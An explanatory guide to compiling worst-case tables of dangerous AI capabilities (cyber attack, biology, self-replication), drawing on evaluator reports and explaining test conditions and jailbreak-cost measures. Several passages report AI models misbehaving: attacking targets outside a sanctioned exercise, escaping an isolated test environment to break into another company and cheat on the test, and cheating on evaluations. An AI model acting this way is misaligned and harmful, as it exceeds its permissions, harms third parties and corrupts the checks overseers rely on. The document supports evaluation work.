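# Worst-case capability tables for AI systems: how they are built, updated and read

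## What a worst-case capability table is and what its terms mean

A worst-case capability table records the strongest result testers have obtained for each AI model on each dangerous capability, and the conditions under which they obtained it. The capabilities are skills that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or copying a model onto new machines without permission. The term "worst-case capability table" is a description, not a standard name. Developers publish such results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), government institutes publish them in test reports, and some public trackers collect them.

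Each entry in the table, called a cell, gives one model's result for one capability under one set of conditions. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. No earlier model had finished the simulation, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

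Both "the model can carry out the whole attack" and "the model gets about two-thirds of the way on average" would be true reports of this result. The average somewhat overstates how far the failed runs got. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged roughly 18, a little over half the attack.

A worst-case table leads with the finished runs because an attacker can discard the failures. Seven failed attempts take money and time, and in a guarded network they might raise an alarm, but they don't undo the three that worked. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with routine work would care much more about the average. This is the reason for distinguishing a worst-case figure, the strongest result under the most permissive conditions tested, from a typical figure, the average or median under stated ordinary conditions.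 The average of 22 steps is only partly a typical figure, because the runs had a very large budget and nobody was defending the network.

### The parts of the cell

A run, or attempt, is one try at a task, ending when the model succeeds, fails or reaches a cut-off. Here the task was a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers ask a model to carry out an attack. Experts build AISI's ranges as chains of machines, services and weaknesses. AISI explains that the attacker starts with access to the network, so the ranges don't test whether a model can break in from outside.

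In The Last Ones, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks involved: scouting the network, exploiting weak points, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine, and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). The attack has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

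Models read and write text in tokens, which are word pieces. The token budget is the most text a model may process in one run. AISI allowed 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

A model's scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. In the original evaluation of The Last Ones, the testers used a standard scaffold, a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, with access to the attack tools of Kali Linux (an operating system for security testers). A better scaffold can change the result while the model stays the same. Building one is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, training or more computing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that after two weeks of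 concentrated elicitation experiments, an improved scaffold raised one model's success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

The model's name can refer to more than one version. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way, and developers sometimes give AISI a checkpoint before the public release. Its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep a deployed model from helping with harm) may differ from those of the public version. Some developers also keep a helpful-only model, which they have trained or adjusted not to refuse harmful requests.

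Laid out with these terms, the April result looks like this:

| Part of the cell | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview (AISI's post names no checkpoint) |
| Capability | Attacking a company network from start to finish without human help |
| Test | The Last Ones, 32 steps, about 20 hours of human work |
| Strongest result | All 32 steps |
| Runs that reached it | 3 of 10 |
| Average over all runs | 22 steps |
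| Token budget | 100 million per run |
| Defenders | None, and no penalty for setting off alerts |
| Safeguards | AISI's post does not give their status |

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so the result is evidence of what the model can do when asked. It doesn't show whether the model would attack a network without being asked, or whether the deployed version would refuse the request.

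Dangerous capability is easy to confuse with misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates the two. An obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, while a disobedient one can be harmless if it isn't good at anything that matters.

Tests of tendency look different from The Last Ones. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers prompted an OpenAI model only to complete a cyber evaluation and watched whether it went on to attack targets outside the exercise. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.) Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no real computer was at risk. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at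 a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The rate is the main result of a test like this, because a model that attacks unasked once in a thousand runs poses a different problem from one that does so in every third run, even if both are equally good at attacking.

One natural way to measure safeguards is by the effort needed to get past them. AISI's experts test this by acting as attackers, which is known as red teaming. They look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. In two tests on biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to find one for the first system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

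It makes sense to measure capability with the safeguards off, because AISI's jailbreaks drew out harmful information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. A test without safeguards therefore approximates what a successful attacker would get. Leaving the safeguards on would also make the results harder to interpret, since a model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. The same applies to tendency. In the simulations with GPT-6 Astra, AISI turned off the filters meant to block unsanctioned cyber activity so it could see what the model would attempt without them.

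The opposite mistake is to read a result obtained without safeguards as a description of the public product. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report on a much harder range, AISI warns that its figures do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

A single event can be evidence of both capability and tendency. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as a convergence of capability and misalignment. A worst-case table lists the break-in under network attack as a demonstrated success, but the fact that nobody had told the models to do it belongs in a separate record because it is evidence of tendency.

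### Why a success is a lower bound

If a model finishes a task, that proves it could do the task in that setting, but an unfinished task shows only that the model didn't do it on that try, with those tools and that budget.

The point can be put as an inequality. Let R(m, c) be the strongest result that model m can reach under conditions c, where c includes the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget and any further training. An attacker may choose from a large set of conditions A. Testers try a much smaller set T, all of which an attacker could also use, and they make only a few runs in each. Then

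best result observed ≤ max R(m, c) over T ≤ max R(m, c) over A.

More testing can raise the worst-case figure but never lower it. The figure is therefore a lower bound, meaning that the true capability is at least that high. AISI's April conclusion accordingly called Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone has gained network access.

A zero in the table deserves even more caution. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. In later testing, the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

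It is hard to say how far the bound lies below a model's true ceiling. AISI acknowledges in the Trends Report that it may underestimate the ceiling because it often cannot train the models further, does not use as much computing as it could during a test, and does not always build a custom scaffold. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* also describes having only a brief window before a model's release to learn as much as possible about it. Testers can narrow the gap with helpful-only models, better tools or changes to a model's weights, but no established method finds the ceiling with high confidence. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that even after GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, AISI said that the capabilities of the models it had tested "likely exceed" what it had reported.

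The inequality depends on the result being what it appears to be. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by cheating has not shown the skill being tested, though it may have shown another. Faults in the test can also make a result misleading. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The model therefore had a better starting position than AISI had intended.

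The bound also does not apply to harder targets. The Last Ones has no active defenders, so finishing it three times does not establish a minimum capability against a network that has them. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### Who makes the tables and who acts on them

Developers test their own models and use the results mainly to decide what protection each model needs before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the process. A developer's safety policy names certain capabilities in advance, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Each marks a capability threshold, the level at which the policy requires stronger protection. The developer then tests whether the model has reached that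 level. A worst-case figure suits this question better than an average, because a developer who waits until the model succeeds reliably may add protection too late.

Testing by AISI helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems come into wide use, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, responded to the Zero Energy results in December 2026. It advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, Engadget reports.

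Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). This seems the right way to use a worst-case figure, which can justify preparing for an attack but does not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

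Evaluators have no common format for reporting results. For The Last Ones, AISI gave the number of finished runs and the average number of steps. In its Trends Report, it mostly gave average success rates and left the models unnamed, so a reader cannot fill in a cell for any particular model. Irregular, a private evaluator, prefers averages by category. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 100% on network attack simulation and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 52% could mean that the model always succeeds on about half of the tasks and never on the rest, or that it succeeds on every task about half of the time. Anyone building a worst-case table would need to know which, because in the second case the model can do every task in the set.

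The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' methods also vary with their resources and with how they plan to deploy a model. Governments have begun to compare their approaches. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and, in AISI's description, continued "outlining international best practice". For now, anyone who wants to compare several models has to assemble the table by hand from documents written for other purposes.

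## Choosing the rows: which capabilities and which kind of measurement

A useful row in a worst-case table names a skill that would make a particular harm more likely, and a test of that skill. A single exam question is too narrow, because answering it correctly harms nobody. "Cyber" is too broad, because a model may be very good at finding software flaws but poor at avoiding detection.

### From a harm to a row

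According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers work backwards from the harm. They pick a broad area of risk and work with specialists on threat scenarios, which describe how severe harm could come about. They can then look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most people who might try to cause that harm, and test whether a model removes them.

Suppose the harm is that a criminal group takes over a company's network and shuts down the business. The group has to get in, gain control of more machines, reach the systems the company depends on, and stay ahead of the defenders. Skilled people do much of this by hand, and their time is scarce, so a model would matter most if it could carry out the attack without them. The row is then "takes over a small company network from the inside, without human help", and The Last Ones is a test for it. The row must include "from the inside" because the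 attacker in AISI's ranges starts with access. Getting in and escaping notice each need a separate row. One possible test for getting in is whether the model can turn a flaw in common software into a working attack.

In biology, the harm might be that someone without advanced training makes and releases a dangerous pathogen. The Forum's example of a bottleneck here is practical laboratory skill, which a novice can't easily get from reading. The row becomes "helps a novice carry out laboratory procedures", and the tests for it vary a lot in cost. The cheapest are multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. A closer test asks the model to work out why an experiment failed. The closest gives novices a safe stand-in for the real work, lets only some of them use the model, and compares the two groups:

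uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

If 10% of novices succeed alone and 30% succeed with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. This entry depends on the users as well as the model, because participants who could already do the work would show almost no uplift, however good the model was.

AISI has published results for several of these steps. By December 2025 models were up to 60% better than its expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. They could also write experimental protocols that later proved feasible in a laboratory. These results don't measure whether a novice with a model would complete the whole scenario.

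The chance of completing a scenario can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest necessary step. If a model gives no help with that step, the step's difficulty protects against the whole scenario, and a high score on another step changes little. But specialists may have picked the wrong step. Even if they picked the right one, a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so it doesn't show that the model gives no help.

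For this reason, developers sometimes run what the Forum calls a threat simulation, which covers a large part of the scenario from end to end. A simulation depends less on guessing the bottleneck correctly, but it takes more resources. Where both kinds of result exist, it seems best to give them separate rows. For a model well behind the leaders, developers can instead compare its general benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe, which takes far fewer resources. The table should mark a result obtained this way as an inference from other tests.

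Working from scenarios leaves out capabilities that nobody has thought of a scenario for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve developers and found that most came close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyber attack. A table that copies its rows from them will have no place for an unexpected capability, so it's worth keeping a row for results from open-ended testing.

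### Four kinds of entry

The same capability can have quite different entries. GPT-6.2 Astra has three for cyber attack. It finished AISI's Zero Energy range. In an OpenAI test built on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choosing on the target machine in 53.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI also judged that it meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers earlier models, uses a fourth kind of entry, the colour zone.

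| Kind of entry | Example | What the entry means |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy | The model did this at least once in this test |
| Test score | 53.5% on the browser test | The model succeeded this often on these tasks with this set-up |
| Threshold | Critical for cybersecurity | The developer judged that the evidence meets its own definition |
| Colour zone | Green for cyber offence, July 2025 | No tested model crossed the assessors' early-warning line |

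An outcome suits a worst-case table best because it is a plain statement of something the model did. It is also coarse, because an outcome row can't distinguish between two models that have both finished a range, or measure anything harder than the range.

Test scores separate models more finely. On the browser test, GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 50.5%, and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 31.5%. But a score means little unless the reader knows what the tasks were. A model that scores 53.5% on recent browser flaws might score 5% or 95% on a different set of tasks, and a perfect score would show only that the tasks were too easy to find the model's limit.

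A threshold entry is a judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the policy's two levels: High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without anyone directing each step.

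OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level on 1 September 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had said only that it "cannot rule out" that level. Either a yes or a no would have misrecorded the August statement, so a threshold row needs at least three possible entries: judged reached, judged not reached, and not ruled out.

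Thresholds can hide large changes. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the browser score rose by 22 percentage points, but the threshold entry stayed at Critical. A model can also be rated Critical without being able to break into every target. Infobae reports that no model managed to attack a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved. That is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which refers to many well-protected systems, but a reader who saw only the word "Critical" could easily assume that it meant all of them.

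Outsiders have trouble checking these judgements. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, so a strong result on the High set doesn't show whether a model has reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, notes that the policy does not discuss the details of the tests. The blogger thezvi read the system card and, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't". The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition, so two developers could have identical test results and enter different levels.

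The levels don't line up between companies either. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) pair a capability with the protection it requires. Google DeepMind has numbered capability levels and, below them, alert thresholds meant as early warnings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how developers tested their models in 2025. Its findings for Anthropic and Google DeepMind stand here beside OpenAI's judgements of November 2026:

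| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber attack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | High | Critical | High |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol (2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Tested against ASL-3 and ASL-4 | No formal threshold | Tested against AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Below the alert threshold | Level 1 not reached, but one alert threshold crossed | Level 1 not reached |

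This table can't be used to rank the companies because of the one-year gap, but it does show how much an entry depends on the policy behind it. Anthropic ran cyber tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, but its policy defined no cyber level that the results could reach. "No formal threshold" therefore describes the policy, not the model's ability. In biology, Anthropic's ASL-3 tests assessed whether a model could help people with little expertise carry out core parts of a biological threat, while its ASL-4 tests assessed whether it could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale research. OpenAI's High level uses a different criterion from either.

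The policies that define thresholds also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. A threshold entry should give the policy's date and version as well as the model's name, or a later reader may mistake a change in definition for a change in capability.

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models, with a cut-off of 10 July 2025, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks an early warning of one. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger protection and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone warrant suspending development or deployment. No model crossed a red line.

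| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Green for all models |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Green for all models |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between models | No zone given |

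Colours are easy to read, which is their main advantage and also a danger. Each one combines a finding with advice about what to do, so two assessors could agree on what a model can do and still choose different colours. Colours also go out of date quickly. Nine months after the cut-off, a newer model finished The Last Ones, so anyone who still relied on the green rating for cyber offence in 2026 would have been badly misled.

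### What goes wrong when rows mix kinds

Two of Shanghai AI Lab's rows, on hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, cover both what a model knows and how readily it refuses to share it. On a combined measure, a model that knows a great deal but always refuses may look about as safe as one that knows very little but answers everything. The row would not show that the first model becomes much more dangerous than the second if someone defeats its refusals.

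A row's title can also mislead. Shanghai AI Lab describes "Uncontrolled AI research" as a test of whether models secretly pursue a different objective while appearing to follow the one they were given, although the title sounds like OpenAI's self-improvement category. The row measures a tendency, so a green result is not evidence that a model would be bad at AI research.

Public trackers need the same care. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in early December 2026, opens by stating that the company tests models for "harmful capabilities". Its most prominent rows instead measure safeguards and behavior. The chemical and biological rows give the chance that one attempt breaks through a model's safeguards, and the reward hacking row gives the share of runs in which a model cheated on an ordinary task.

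| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Pasting the first two columns into a capability table would make GPT-6.2 Astra look nearly harmless in chemistry and biology, although OpenAI judged the model High in that area. The two findings can both be correct, since a model may be able to give dangerous help but very rarely do so.

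These percentages aren't worst-case figures for safeguards either, because they count single attempts and attackers can try again. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, covering 26 models, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but about 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures safeguards by how much it would cost to break them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 for all the domains tested and $24 for cyber alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude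 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

A price like this is an upper bound on what an attacker needs to spend, whereas a capability result is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a jailbreak was found for $58, an attacker needs at most $58, and a more skilful one might need less. The $14,000 figure is weaker evidence because it applies only to the kinds of attack FAR.AI ran. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and it notes that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. It also warns that the dollar amounts measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

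The price of unlocking a model shows how cheaply an attacker can reach whatever capability the model has, but not how capable the model is. It therefore belongs next to the capability row, in its own column. An attacker who can choose between models will look for one that is both capable enough and cheap enough to unlock, and identifying it takes both columns.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured capability and refusal separately when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. It received versions of the same checkpoint with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio found no clear jump in biological capability over earlier models, but refusals changed sharply. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio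 reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. Versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. A row combining capability and refusal would have shown a large fall in danger even though the model's capabilities had stayed much the same.

### Why the rows should not be added into one index

There is a real demand for a single number. A regulator with limited time wants to know which model is most dangerous, and a table with twenty rows of different kinds doesn't answer that. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, start from the same question and still decline to give one score. They test twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology under one protocol and report a profile:

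φ = ⟨K, D, (RR, H)⟩.

K measures the hazardous knowledge a model discloses in answering multiple-choice questions, with harder questions counting for more. D measures how well the deployed service resists an automated attacker over a long exchange. RR is the share of harmful requests the model does not comply with, and H measures how usable the harmful content is when it complies.

They keep the measures separate partly because K is on a statistical scale of ability, D and H are marks against a rubric, and RR is a proportion, so adding them would be meaningless. The results also support keeping them separate. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and models with strong defences did not produce less usable content once they complied. Correlations between knowledge, defence and harm ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, too weak to use one as a substitute for the others.

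For a related reason, RR and H have to stay a pair rather than be combined into one number. Suppose one model complies with 2% of harmful requests and gives answers rated 90 out of 100 for usefulness, while another complies with 30% and gives answers rated 6. Multiplying the rate by the rating gives 1.8 for both, but an attacker who can keep asking would much prefer the first.

The profile covers what an outsider can get through a commercial service with the provider's filters in place, so it is not a capability ceiling. Those filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. The profile also leaves out long autonomous tasks and physical work. Jin and colleagues use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk, because their language-model judge gave marks 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did.

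Even when all the rows share a scale, averaging them hides the worst cases that the table is meant to show. Irregular's scores for GPT-6 Astra, 100% on network attack simulation and 52% on evasion, average 76%. A model that scored 76% on both would have the same average, though it would fail about a quarter of the network attacks that GPT-6 Astra completes. A developer could also lower its average by making a model worse at several minor tasks while its most dangerous skill improved. Gray Swan's cheating row is already an average over 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could hide one scenario in which the model cheats in 20% of runs.

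The highest cell can exaggerate the risk, because serious harm usually takes several skills together. A model that excels at network attack but always sets off the alarm may not get far. Averaging the cells into an index doesn't fix this, since an average lets strength in one skill make up for the complete absence of another. If a harm needs two skills at once, testers can add a row that requires both, such as a cyber range with active defenders, and see whether the model finishes it.

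## Writing down the conditions of each cell

Two cells in the same row can differ because the models differ or because the testers treated the models differently. Suppose model m₁ got its result under conditions c₁, and model m₂ got its result under conditions c₂. In the notation used earlier, the gap between them is

R(m₁, c₁) − R(m₂, c₂) = [R(m₁, c₁) − R(m₂, c₁)] + [R(m₂, c₁) − R(m₂, c₂)].

The first bracket is the difference between the models under the same conditions, which is usually what a reader wants to know. The second is the effect of changing the conditions on a single model. A table that gives only the results shows the sum, so the reader can't tell how much comes from each.

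Each cell needs eleven fields alongside its figure: the exact model version, the state of the safeguards, the tools and scaffold, the starting access, the defences, any human help, the number of runs, the token budget, the scoring rule, the tester and the date. AISI's Zero Energy range is a good example because nearly all of these fields change what its result means.

### The Zero Energy range

The Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The designers planted a route to the goal in AISI's earlier ranges but not in this one, and the NCSC found no complete route when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

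The network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. (Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it.) According to Help Net Security, the protections include a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for attacks).

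The model's task was to take over the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in Administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with this kind of hash without learning the password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

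### The model version and its safeguards

A comparison between two models can depend on which checkpoint was tested. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. A table that lists only "Mythos Preview" could show it level with GPT-5.5 or twice as successful, depending on which checkpoint's result the compiler found.

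For Zero Energy, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI pointed this out after the results appeared, and said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). The cell should read "pre-release version, November 2026", since the name alone would suggest that AISI tested the public product.

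Leaving out whether safeguards were on can reverse a comparison between models. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. GPT-6 Astra might well look like the weaker attacker with safeguards on because it refuses more often, but when the cyber safeguards were off, it solved a range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

"Safeguards on" can also cover different conditions. OpenAI applies a stricter policy to accounts it considers higher risk, so two testers could send the same requests to the same model and get different answers. Runs with "safeguards off" may still be supervised. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* notes that AISI monitored the Zero Energy runs separately to keep the models within the bounds of the test. If such a monitor can interrupt a run, the cell should record this,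 because an interrupted run can look like a failed one.

### Tools, starting access, defences and human help

A weakness in the scaffold, the software around a model, is easy to mistake for a limit of the model itself. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that earlier work on CAI, a framework for building security agents, had judged fully autonomous systems premature and human operators still necessary for effective operations. Another agent, ARTEMIS, then worked for 10 hours without human oversight and found critical vulnerabilities in a hardened real environment. Gray Swan concludes that better scaffolding can solve many of the problems that agents meet on complex tasks. If a cell had recorded only "needs a human operator", readers could have attributed to the model a limit that may have come from the scaffold.

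In Zero Energy, the models worked from a Kali Linux machine and built or repaired some of their own tools. They had no internet access, which someone compiling a table could easily overlook. An attacker can look up documentation or download published attack code, so testing offline may understate what a model could do. But AISI had good reason to be careful, because earlier in 2026 agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

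A model's starting access determines which part of an attack the result covers. A model that starts with an administrator's password and one that starts with only a network connection may both "take over the network", but the second has done much more. The models in Zero Energy started with a network connection and no login credentials. The router error mentioned earlier gave them more reach than AISI intended.

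Leaving out the defences makes a result look more general than it is. Endpoint protection was running in Zero Energy and could block an action, but there was no security team, and no person or AI system to investigate an alert and cut the attacker off. The entry "Endpoint protection: yes" would be accurate but would give a poor idea of what the model faced.

AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects password hashes and other login secrets from theft, because it worked badly with the range's nested virtual machines. The goal of the exercise was to steal a password hash, so turning the feature off may have removed a real obstacle. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A reader who saw only the word "hardened" would probably assume both protections were in place.

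AISI gave the models the objective and no hints. It expected better results if a person steered the model, according to Help Net Security. A table that doesn't record human help could credit a model with a skilled operator's decisions, or make an unaided model look weaker than one helped by an expert. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result belongs in the row for autonomous attack and the row for uplift stays empty.

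### Runs, budgets and scoring

The number of runs shows how many chances the model had, and the entry needs a note on any run the testers left out. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's figure is 11 of 11 because an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth run short. "11 of 12" would suggest that the model failed once, so the entry should say "11 of 11" and mention the lost run.

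Leaving that run out is reasonable, but it might introduce some bias. Long runs have more time to hit a technical fault, and runs tend to take longer when the model is doing badly. If the faults fall mostly on difficult runs, discarding those runs inflates the success rate. Here the effect is small, since the rate would be 92% if the lost run had failed and 100% if it had succeeded, and the worst-case figure is the same either way.

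For GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of runs matters more. Failing all of three attempts would be much weaker evidence of inability than failing all of fifty. The cell should also record how the testers decided when to stop. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they have settled. That is a sensible use of computing, but it means the number of runs can depend on the results.

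The token budget matters most when a model fails, because the model may have run out of tokens. AISI found that raising the compute limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. The budget is also different from the number of tokens used. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, but that figure doesn't show what the limit was.

Even the number of tokens used needs a definition. Over the median time of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens is roughly 1,300 tokens a second. That is much faster than a large model normally writes, so most of the total was probably text the model read, perhaps the same text many times. A tester who counted only the text the model wrote would report a far smaller number for the same run.

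Time and cost are results as well as conditions, and they need similar care. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI based these costs on OpenAI's public prices. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it assumed that both models had the same price per token. The comparison therefore reflects differences in token use, and an attacker's actual costs could be quite different. It also leaves out the money spent on failed runs.

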